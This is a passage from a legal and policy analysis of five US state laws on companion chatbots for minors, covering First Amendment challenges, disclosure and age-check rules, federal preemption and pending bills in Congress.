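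Oregon's law would be especially hard to challenge in advance. A company that challenges a law normally sues the official who enforces it, but only injured people can enforce this one. In 2021 the US Supreme Court largely refused to let abortion providers challenge a Texas law in advance because it relied on private lawsuits. An operator in Oregon will probably have to wait until a user sues and then raise the First Amendment as a defence.

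### Is a chatbot's output speech, and whose?

The First Amendment protects a novel in which a vampire declares his love to a schoolgirl. It is less clear whether the amendment protects the same words when a chatbot says them to a real schoolgirl, because no person wrote them.

An operator can argue that a chatbot's words are the operator's own speech, since it instructs the model and decides what characters may say, much as an editor decides what to print. Matthew Bergman, founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, disagrees, telling Bloomberg that nobody intends a chatbot's output to communicate a person's thoughts (Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*).

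Users may have a stronger claim than operators. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive Communist publications from abroad, without deciding whether the foreign publishers had rights of their own. By the same reasoning, a user could have a right to receive a chatbot's answers even if nobody counts as the speaker. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues for protecting AI output and treats the dispute as one about government control of what people can learn.

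The main ruling so far came on 21 May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death. Character.AI asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, and she refused. She wrote only that she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. Some headlines said she had rejected free speech rights for chatbots, though *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025), an Associated Press story in The Star, adds "at least for now". Conway let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

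The settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review her ruling, and no later decision seems to have resolved the question. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Bloomberg that leaving chatbot output unprotected would allow restrictions based on viewpoint. A state could then forbid chatbots to criticise its governor, which most judges would want to avoid.

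Conway did accept that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive speech. A later appeals court decision on social media, the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), could make that harder. Two of the three judges concluded that NetChoice could not assert the rights of minors who use its members' sites. Judge Eric Clay reasoned that the companies profit from minors' heavy use, which may be what harms the minors. If another court followed *Yost* and also doubted that chatbot output was the company's own speech, the company might have no speech right to invoke in defense of its conversations with teenagers. The teenagers or their parents would have to challenge the law themselves.

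### How closely would a court examine the laws?

If a law burdens protected speech, the government has to justify it. How much justification a court demands depends mainly on whether the law applies because of the speech's content. For example, a limit on the volume of every loudspeaker is content-neutral, while a limit on loudspeakers playing love songs is content-based.

| Test | When it applies | What the state must show |
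|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The law does not burden protected speech | A conceivable legitimate reason |
| Factual disclosure test | The law makes a business state an undisputed fact about its service | A reasonable link to a real problem, without an undue burden |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law burdens speech, whatever the speech says | An important interest, and no much greater burden on speech than necessary |
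| Strict scrutiny | The law depends on the content of speech | A compelling interest, and the least restrictive way of serving it |

Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, but Ohio's did in *Yost*. It requires parental consent before a child under 16 can open an account on many social media sites. Judge Clay found it content-based because officials could consider a site's subject matter, music and celebrities when deciding whether children were likely to use it, and because the law exempted sites where users only comment on news stories.

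The chatbot laws have similar features. Hawaii and Oregon cover only chatbots that ask unprompted questions about emotional subjects. In Idaho, a video game chatbot can lose the video game exemption by discussing self-harm. Under Clay's approach, a company could argue that strict scrutiny applies even to a rule that is neutral on its own, such as the ban on unpredictable rewards, because the content of conversations determines which products it covers.

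### Required notices

Courts usually apply the disclosure test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. The required statement must be "purely factual and uncontroversial", and the duty to disclose it must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. "You are talking to AI" is a fact about the operator's own service that no operator disputes. The general notices in Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa and Oregon are the easiest to defend because they apply only where a reasonable person would otherwise be misled.

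Repeated notices are harder to justify. In 2018 the Supreme Court blocked California from requiring unlicensed pregnancy centres to post notices about their status, partly because the state had not shown that the notice addressed a real problem. A chatbot company could argue that most users already know they are talking to software and that no experiment shows repeated reminders help them. Washington could answer that younger children may forget and that each notice takes only seconds. FIRE, a free speech organisation, objects to such reminders. Hawaii, Idaho and Iowa are in a stronger position than Washington because they also let companies use a permanent label.

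A reminder to take a break is advice, not a fact, so *Zauderer* may not protect it. The closest comparison is warning labels on social media. NetChoice (2026) is challenging Minnesota's labels, and its complaint cites a federal judge's 2025 decision blocking Colorado's requirement to warn minors. Colorado has appealed to the Tenth Circuit. NetChoice has since sued New York, and Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, accuses the state of using websites as its mouthpieces. Bilyk (2026), in *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*, describes a similar suit against California. Suggesting a break after three hours is much milder than these labels, which make disputed claims about mental health.

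Crisis referrals also fit the disclosure test imperfectly, because chatbot companies don't run 988. In the 2018 case, the court also rejected a required notice about state-funded services that included abortion. A suicide hotline is far less controversial, and a state would have a strong argument that telling a suicidal user about it is the least intrusive way to help. None of the five laws requires the harsher measure that FIRE objects to in a New York bill, a 24-hour shutdown of some companion chatbots after signs of possible self-harm.

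### Sexual, romantic and emotional content

The limits on sexual content have the most support in earlier cases. Since 1968 the Supreme Court has let states keep some sexual material from minors even when adults have a right to it. States also punish adults who urge children to have sex, so they can probably make a company take reasonable steps to stop its chatbot from doing the same. Washington's ban on "suggestive dialogue" is more vulnerable, because many novels for teenagers contain suggestive dialogue that is far from obscene.

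There is no similar exception for romance. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The court was not persuaded by California's argument that interactivity made games especially harmful. It also found that the state's studies showed at best a correlation between the games and small effects. A company would cite the same weakness in the research on chatbots and loneliness.

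States have some better evidence, including Juliana Peralta's chat logs and De Freitas et al.'s experiments on chatbots' manipulative responses to goodbyes. But those experiments found only short delays in users leaving, and only among adults, so a court applying *Brown* strictly could find this evidence insufficient to justify a ban on building romantic bonds.

Judge Clay was more lenient in *Yost*, accepting evidence of a "potentially significant connection" between social media and conditions such as depression. Calvert (2026) argues in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* that *Brown* required proof of direct causation. Clay distinguished *Brown* partly by noting that Ohio did not restrict which ideas platforms could show children. The chatbot laws restrict what a chatbot can say to a minor, so even his reading would offer limited support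 for their rules on romance.

Supporters answer that the laws regulate a product's design. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026) argues that a government that can restrict a physical product can also restrict its digital version. On this view, a state that keeps children away from slot machines could also ban them from children's companion apps.

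A ruling on California's "addictive feeds" law gives this argument some support. The law restricts feeds that select posts for minors based on their past behaviour. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to block it, describing such feeds as a "mirror" of users' interests and not as speech, according to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026). An operator could reply that a feed arranges existing posts, while a chatbot writes new sentences.

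A useful test is whether a regulator could find a violation without reading the conversation. An app's code and records would show whether it awards coins at random, but a regulator would have to read the conversation to find excessive praise or a guilt-inducing goodbye. The test isn't perfect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for most western states, found that California's rule on displaying "like" counts to minors was probably unconstitutional, but that the challenge to the feed limits was likely to fail. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* (2025) describes separate suits that Meta, Google and TikTok filed after that decision.

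The rules against encouraging suicide might also violate the First Amendment. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down a criminal ban on encouraging suicide but left the ban on assisting it in place. Washington's and Oregon's rules have a better chance because requiring companies to take reasonable measures is less severe than prosecuting a human speaker, and the interest in protecting children is stronger.

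### Age checks

The five laws don't require age checks, so this issue mainly concerns Colorado, Georgia, California and New York. The leading case is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that adults had to accept the check because it was important to shield children from sexually explicit content, according to WUSF (2025).

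The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the checks controlled access to material that states may lawfully keep from children, which made the burden on adults incidental. States may not lawfully keep most of a general chatbot's output from children. A 15-year-old has a right to read its explanation of photosynthesis or its commentary on a poem, so checking every user's age would burden speech that is lawful for all of them. Adults who wanted to discuss an illness anonymously would also have more reason to object.

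Georgia's chatbot law fits *Paxton* best, because its age assurance duty applies only to features that might produce sexually explicit content. Requiring an age check before any conversation, as Oklahoma's SB 1521 proposed in February, would be much harder to defend. Colorado's duty to estimate ages falls between them, since an estimate based on behaviour doesn't require most adults to show a document.

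Some courts may extend *Paxton* anyway. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt sees *Yost* as a sign that *Paxton*'s reasoning is spreading beyond pornography (Masnick and Gellis). The Supreme Court has also declined to block two broader state laws at an early stage. In August 2025 it let Mississippi enforce age verification on social media during a lawsuit. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with that order but wrote that NetChoice could eventually show the law to be unconstitutional (Our Tupelo, *Supreme Court allows enforcement of Mississippi social media age verification law*). In July 2026 the court let Texas require parental permission for minors to download most apps while litigation continues (Totenberg and Martin 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*). These orders did not decide whether either law is constitutional.

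A pending case in Vermont could affect duties like Colorado's. *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* (Sugue, 2026) reports NetChoice's complaint that the law requires "proportionate" age assurance without defining the term or protecting companies that choose one method over another. Companies could make a similar complaint about Colorado's phrase "commercially reasonable", although the state's draft rules would address part of it.

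### What the social media cases suggest

NetChoice won most of its early cases. *Yost* quotes a 2025 decision from a federal court in Georgia noting that judges had blocked nearly all of the other state laws NetChoice had challenged. States, including Georgia, have since done better, as Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) reports. But NetChoice has pointed to two Arkansas laws that courts blocked in 2025. MediaPost's *NetChoice Wants Court To Block Nebraska Minor-Monitoring Law* (2026) covers a dispute over tools for parents, which Idaho, Iowa and Hawaii also require.

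| State law | Ruling | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio: parental consent for under-16s | Sixth Circuit upheld it, June 2026 | NetChoice was preparing a Supreme Court petition in October |
| Georgia: limits on access for under-16s | Eleventh Circuit rejected NetChoice's challenge, October 2026 | State won on appeal |
| California: limits on personalised feeds | Federal judge refused to block it, August 2026 | Not a final ruling on the law |
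| Mississippi: age checks and parental consent | Supreme Court allowed enforcement, August 2025 | Not a final ruling on the law |
| Texas: parental permission for apps | Supreme Court allowed enforcement, July 2026 | Lawsuits continuing in lower courts |
| Arkansas: age verification (Act 689) | Federal judge blocked it permanently, March 2025 | State has since passed related laws, which NetChoice also challenged |
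| Colorado: warnings to minors | Federal judge blocked it, 2025 | State appealed to the Tenth Circuit |
| Nebraska: tools for monitoring minors' messages | Federal judge allowed enforcement of this part, 2026 | NetChoice appealed in July |

The California litigation matters most for the chatbot laws because federal appeals from Hawaii, Idaho, Oregon and Washington go to the Ninth Circuit. Appeals from Iowa go to the Eighth Circuit, which also covers Arkansas, Minnesota and Nebraska. Neither court has to follow *Yost*. That decision is also weaker than its result suggests, because Judge Alice Batchelder agreed with the outcome but wrote separately, and Judge Kevin Ritz dissented and would have found that the Ohio law failed strict scrutiny under *Brown*. MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026) reports NetChoice's claim that the Ohio law restricts "massive quantities" of protected speech.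 If the Supreme Court takes the case, it could decide how much evidence of harm states need.

### The best case on each side

The best argument for the laws is that a companion chatbot, unlike a book or a video game, talks to one particular 14-year-old, remembers her fears and responds when she tries to leave. States regulate teachers and therapists who work with children, even though much of that work is talking. A rule against pressing a child to stay also doesn't keep any idea from her, since she can still find it elsewhere or in a story the same chatbot tells about other people.

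The best argument against the laws is that affection and sympathy are lawful in every other medium, and a state can't restrict them just because it distrusts the source. Vague terms make the problem worse, because a company that doesn't know when praise becomes "excessive" may make its chatbot cold towards every teenager. Companies can also point to less restrictive measures, such as parental controls. The judge who blocked Mississippi's law relied partly on evidence that parents already had many tools for controlling children's online access, according to SCOTUSblog. NetChoice's Minnesota complaint quotes *Chiles v. Salazar*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision about talk therapy for minors, for the principle that no official may "silence our voices".

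Opponents have the better argument against rules on ordinary praise and romance, while the states have the better argument for rules on sexual solicitation, random rewards and a clear AI notice. Washington's act is therefore the most vulnerable of the five to a First Amendment challenge, because of its hourly notices and its list of eight manipulative techniques. Hawaii's is probably the safest because negotiators removed the rules on romantic relationships, although its absolute ban on discouraging a minor from leaving could still make it vulnerable.

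A company is unlikely to overturn a whole act. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent two social media cases back because the lower courts had not properly considered the full range of situations the laws covered. Challenges to particular applications are easier to win, and judges usually try to remove an invalid provision without striking down the rest. If a court struck down Washington's rules on praise and romantic bonds, companies there would probably still have to show notices, block sexual content and refer suicidal users to help.

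## Can the federal government override the laws?

Congress could override all five laws by passing a statute, but it has not. A president cannot override them by executive order. Donald Trump issued an order against state AI laws in December 2025, and governors signed all five chatbot laws after that. The two chatbot bills that have gone furthest in Congress would leave stricter state laws in place. As of early December 2026, the Justice Department does not appear to have sued over any companion chatbot law.

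### How preemption works

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal law overrides, or "preempts," a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can expressly replace state law on a subject. Otherwise, courts look for a conflict. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), laws conflict if nobody can obey both or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

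If Congress required chatbots to send minors a notice every three hours, a company could obey both that rule and Washington State's by sending a notice every hour. If Congress instead banned sending notices more often than every three hours, the company could not obey both, and the federal rule would override Washington State's.

Federal agencies can also displace state law through regulations, but only if Congress has given them the power. An executive order merely instructs federal officials. IA Magazine's *Trump Takes Aim at State Regulation of AI* points out that the December order gives the Justice Department no new powers and does not invalidate any state law.

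In 2025, Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a larger bill, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025).

### What the December 2025 order says

Trump signed the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on 11 December 2025. It requires the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

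The order also required the Commerce Department to publish a review identifying "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States with laws identified in the review would lose access to federal broadband funds not needed for building networks, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies had to consider whether they could withhold discretionary grants from states unless those states agreed not to enforce such laws.

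Two further instructions could affect chatbot laws. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs. The second instruction applies poorly to these laws, because a rule that stops a chatbot from claiming to be human prevents a false output.

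The order's exception for child safety applies only to the legislative recommendation that White House advisers had to prepare, which could not propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety. The task force, the Commerce review and the funding conditions have no such exception. Cody Maynard, the Oklahoma sponsor who saw no conflict between his bill and the order, was only partly right, because the administration could challenge a child safety law without violating the order.

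Even with the exception, it is unclear how much of each chatbot law counts as a child safety protection. Limits on chatbots flirting with minors surely count. Crisis protocols and general AI notices also protect adults, so a future proposal could preempt those parts and leave the rest.

A lawsuit against the five laws would face difficulties. The laws apply equally to local and out-of-state companies, and in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sales even though it mainly affected farmers elsewhere. The state laws also don't contradict any federal regulation on companion chatbots, because none exists. A First Amendment challenge would probably be more promising, at least against the rules on praise and romance.

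### What the administration has done since

The Commerce review was due by 11 March 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. Baker Botts expected it to focus on laws that require altering truthful outputs or making disclosures that may violate the First Amendment (*March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*). It is unclear whether the department has published the review. A review finished on time could not have listed any of the five laws as existing law, because the first, Washington's, was not signed until 24 March.

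On 20 March the White House released a framework of recommendations for legislation. The framework is not binding, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, but the White House uses it to ask Congress to require privacy protections and age verification for AI services that children are likely to use. The White House also calls for safeguards against sexual exploitation and encouragement of self-harm, according to NTD's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026). These aims overlap considerably with the state laws, although none of the five requires age verification. The White House also recommends preempting certain state AI laws, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*.

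The White House has pressed at least one state directly, telling Utah legislators in February 2026 that it opposed HB 286. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to publish safety and child protection plans. It was not a companion chatbot bill, but its case shows that the administration may oppose bills that include child protections.

A second executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), followed on 2 June. It opens by criticising "overly burdensome regulation", but its main provisions concern other matters. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* lists cybersecurity requirements and a voluntary framework for releasing advanced models.

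Despite federal pressure, states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump's warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Idaho and Iowa, both with Republican governors, enacted their chatbot laws despite the risk to their federal funding. The administration has been silent so far, perhaps because it does not object to these laws or because it chose other targets first. It could still sue Washington or Oregon next year.

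### The main bills in Congress

Congress has considered both banning minors from companion chatbots and making the products safer.

| Proposal | Main terms | Furthest step | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | No AI companions for minors; age checks for companions; AI notices on all chatbots | Senate committee approved it 22–0, 30 April 2026 | Keeps those at least as protective |
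| KIDS Act, March version | AI notices and break reminders, within a larger package | House committee approved it without Democratic votes | Would have preempted state laws on children's online safety |
| KIDS Act, June version | AI notices, breaks and crisis resources, within a larger package | House passed it 267–117, 29 June 2026 | Preempts only conflicting laws; keeps stronger protections |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | A general framework for AI | Published in June 2026 | Preempts laws related to AI development for three years |

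Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The committee's version, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), would make companies freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved they were an adult, and a typed birth date would not be enough. The original bill required age checks for all chatbots, but the committee limited them to AI companions.

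That limit may matter less than it seems, because the bill's definition includes a chatbot that simulates a sustained emotional interaction and "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". A general assistant could fit that description if a teenager confided in it every night. OpenAI might then have to check ages for ChatGPT or prevent it from having such conversations.

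The penalties are also much higher than in the states. A company could owe up to $250,000 for each violation, so failing to show 2,000 required opening notices could cost as much as $500 million, while Idaho and Iowa usually cap penalties at $500,000. The bill creates separate offences, with fines of the same size, for knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to kill themselves.

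The GUARD Act would not override the five state laws, because it expressly preserves any state law that is at least as protective of users. A state law that lets minors use companions could be considered less protective, but none of the five gives minors a right to use one, so a company could comply with both federal and state law by barring minors. State limits on romance and pleading would then matter mainly for minors who passed as adults and for chatbots outside the federal definition.

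The committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously (Office of Senator Hawley, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026), and members of the House introduced a matching bill the same day (K-12 Dive). The Senate bill has been on the calendar since 11 May (Bill Sponsor). Hawley demanded an immediate floor vote (Fox News, *Hawley champions GUARD Act*), but none appears to have followed.

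The KIDS Act has advanced further in Congress because its chatbot rules, which come from a bill called the SAFE BOTs Act, are milder and form part of a larger package on children's online safety. Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* reported in March that the rules would require chatbots to give a clear AI notice and advise children to take a break after three hours of continuous chatting, and would prohibit them from posing as licensed professionals. The version the House passed also includes suicide prevention resources, according to the Office of Congresswoman Schrier. Neither account mentions a limit on romance or on discouraging a child from leaving the conversation.

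The March version would have preempted state laws on children's online safety, which was one reason Democrats opposed it. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the two parties then agreed to set a national minimum instead. The Congressional Research Service says the version the House passed would preserve state laws giving "greater protection to minors", along with state tort and product liability law. Washington State's hourly notices and Oregon's limits on romance would therefore survive.

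The federal bill could still add protections for teenagers in Idaho. Its chatbot duties would apply when a company "should have known" that a user was a minor, a broader standard than any of the five states use. A girl whose remarks about school did not meet Idaho's "reasonably certain" test might still be entitled to a break reminder under the federal bill.

The Senate commerce committee unanimously approved its own package of four bills on 5 August, including one that would create "family accounts" for parents to manage a child's use of chatbots, according to *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* notes that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

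The two chambers disagree mainly over the Kids Online Safety Act, a social media bill included in both packages. The Senate version would require platforms to take reasonable care in designing features to prevent certain harms, while the House version would require reasonable policies to address them. This dispute over social media is delaying chatbot rules that both parties largely agree on.

Senators have also introduced narrower bills. In June, John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed the SAFE KIDS Act to address emotional dependence, privacy and parental controls, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports that Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed a ban on romantic interactions between chatbots and children in July.

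The most serious threat to the state laws may be a deal over other legislation. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the administration was negotiating to block state AI laws in return for passing the Kids Online Safety Act, protections against AI imitations of real people, and federal age verification. *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act* (Zweifel-Keegan) suggests that House leaders may have expected White House support for that bill in exchange for later supporting AI legislation that overrides state laws.

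A deal's effect on chatbots would depend on its wording. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would suspend state laws "related to AI development" for three years. The five chatbot laws would probably fall outside that phrase because they mostly regulate how companies offer a finished product. But a company might need to retrain its model to stop it flirting with minors, and could argue that this requirement regulates development. Congress could prevent this dispute by expressly exempting rules on how chatbots interact with users.

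### Existing federal law and the FTC inquiry

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, make money from engagement and enforce their age limits. The recipients included OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and Character.AI's parent company. The commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It does not appear to have published its findings. The commission began a similar study of social media companies in December 2020 and published a report almost four years later.

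The FTC's inquiry cannot preempt a state law, but it could provide internal company data that researchers lack, such as how often teenagers receive sexual messages or how long they keep chatting after a reminder. The FTC can also sue companies for deceptive or unfair practices under existing law, as state attorneys general do under their own states' laws.

The main federal law on children's privacy, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), generally requires a parent's consent before a service collects personal information from a child under 13. It applies if the service is directed to children or the company actually knows the child's age. COPPA bars states from imposing liability that is inconsistent with its rules, but it mainly regulates data, not what a chatbot says. The Ninth Circuit, which covers all of the five states except Iowa, has let people bring state claims over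 conduct that COPPA prohibits.

COPPA may influence companies more through the burden of complying with it. If a company learns that a chatbot user is 11, it has to follow federal consent rules as well as the state's limits on content, which gives it another reason not to ask users their age.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. A social media company can invoke it over a user's post. A chatbot's operator has a weaker claim because its own system writes the replies, and the statute does not protect anyone responsible even "in part" for creating the information. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 when it asked a judge to dismiss the Garcia case.

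The Section 230 defence is more plausible where users create the characters. If a user writes a sexual description of a character and Character.AI displays it, the content came from the user. The defence is weaker for the character's later messages to a 14-year-old, because the company's model generated them. Section 230 should also have little effect on duties to show notices or adopt a crisis protocol, because a company can do both without removing anything a user wrote.

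### Could one product satisfy all five laws?

According to the December order, 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. The five chatbot laws differ but do not necessarily conflict. A company could build one version of its chatbot around the strictest requirement on each point.

| Part of the product | Design that should satisfy all five | States that determine it |
|---|---|---|
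| Notices to adults | At the start and every three hours | Washington |
| Notices to minors | At the start and every hour, with a suggestion to take a break | Washington, Hawaii and Oregon |
| Who gets the version for minors | Anyone the company has reason to believe is under 18, and all users of a product directed to minors | Oregon and Washington |
| Sex and romance | No explicit or suggestive content, comments on the user's body or romantic role-play | All five |
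| Rewards | None intended to keep a minor chatting | Oregon |
| Goodbyes | Nothing that discourages a minor from leaving | Hawaii |
| Talk of suicide | Evidence-based detection, a referral to 988 and further help if the user continues; eating disorders included | Oregon and Washington |
| Parental tools | Controls for screen time, privacy and account settings | Hawaii, Idaho and Iowa |

This design appears to comply with all five laws. The laws set minimums, and none requires something that another forbids. Hawaii's legislators disapproved of mandatory ID checks, for instance, but no other state in the group requires them. The claim that these laws make a single national product impossible is therefore wrong.

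Reporting requirements are harder to combine because Washington, Oregon and Hawaii have different rules for counting or reporting crisis referrals. An operator would have to record why each referral appeared and prepare three reports from the same data. This is inconvenient but probably manageable for a company that can run a chatbot.

If the company uses a single design, one strict state can also affect the product that people in other states receive. Hawaii deliberately left romance out of its law, but a teenager there would still lose romantic role-play if the company applied Washington's rule everywhere. The company could offer a separate version in Hawaii, though it might decide that this was not worth the extra work.

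Conflict becomes a more serious concern as other states add rules. For example, New York's limit on memory is in tension with Oregon's requirement that companies give further help to users who keep talking about suicide. A company can obey both by giving that help without using earlier conversations, but the help may be worse.

### The argument over a single national standard

Supporters of a national standard worry more about future state laws than about these five. ITIF warns that nearly 100 state chatbot bills could produce a patchwork that complicates compliance without protecting children much. Even a company that always follows the strictest rule has to identify it and check again whenever a legislature changes its law. OpenAI can employ lawyers to do this, but a three-person company with a homework app may decide to exclude minors instead, even though its product might be safer than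 the alternatives.

A national standard would also protect children in states without chatbot laws. Whether children are told that they are talking to software should not depend on which state they live in. A 13-year-old in Oklahoma can use the same companion chatbot as one in Oregon, but Oklahoma has no chatbot law to protect her.

The main argument against preempting state laws now is that Congress has no law to replace them. Oregon passed its bill in 31 days, while the GUARD Act has still not passed more than a year after its introduction, despite a unanimous committee vote. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) describes states as filling a gap left by Congress. A three-year ban on state laws could leave a 14-year-old unprotected until she is 17.

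States can also try different rules, but the results will show which work only if companies keep some differences between states and share their data. Researchers could then compare teenagers in Washington, who will get hourly notices, with those in Idaho, where a permanent label is enough. If companies use one design everywhere, teenagers in both states will see the same notices and researchers will have nothing to compare.

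A federal minimum would be better than full preemption or leaving everything to the states. Congress could set common definitions and a single reporting format, which would remove much of the avoidable cost, while letting states add stronger protections. Companies would still face some variation, but that is reasonable until a federal law protects minors at least as well as the stronger state laws do. The chatbot rules in the KIDS Act do not seem to provide that level of protection.

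### What the November 2026 elections changed

Congress had made little progress before the elections. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills in September. Late that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to act on the dangers of AI before the elections.

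Democrats then won both chambers and will take control in January 2027. A bill that cancels state laws outright is now less likely, because Democratic leaders will decide what reaches the floor and their party opposed preemption in the March version of the KIDS Act. A compromise is still possible, since Trahan, a Democrat, co-wrote the draft that has a three-year preemption period.

A strong federal chatbot law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees this as a chance for lighter regulation that both sides could accept. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible.

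The GUARD Act, the KIDS Act and the other pending bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, unless both chambers pass them first. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce any that lapse. The Oregon and Washington laws take effect on 1 January, before this Congress ends.
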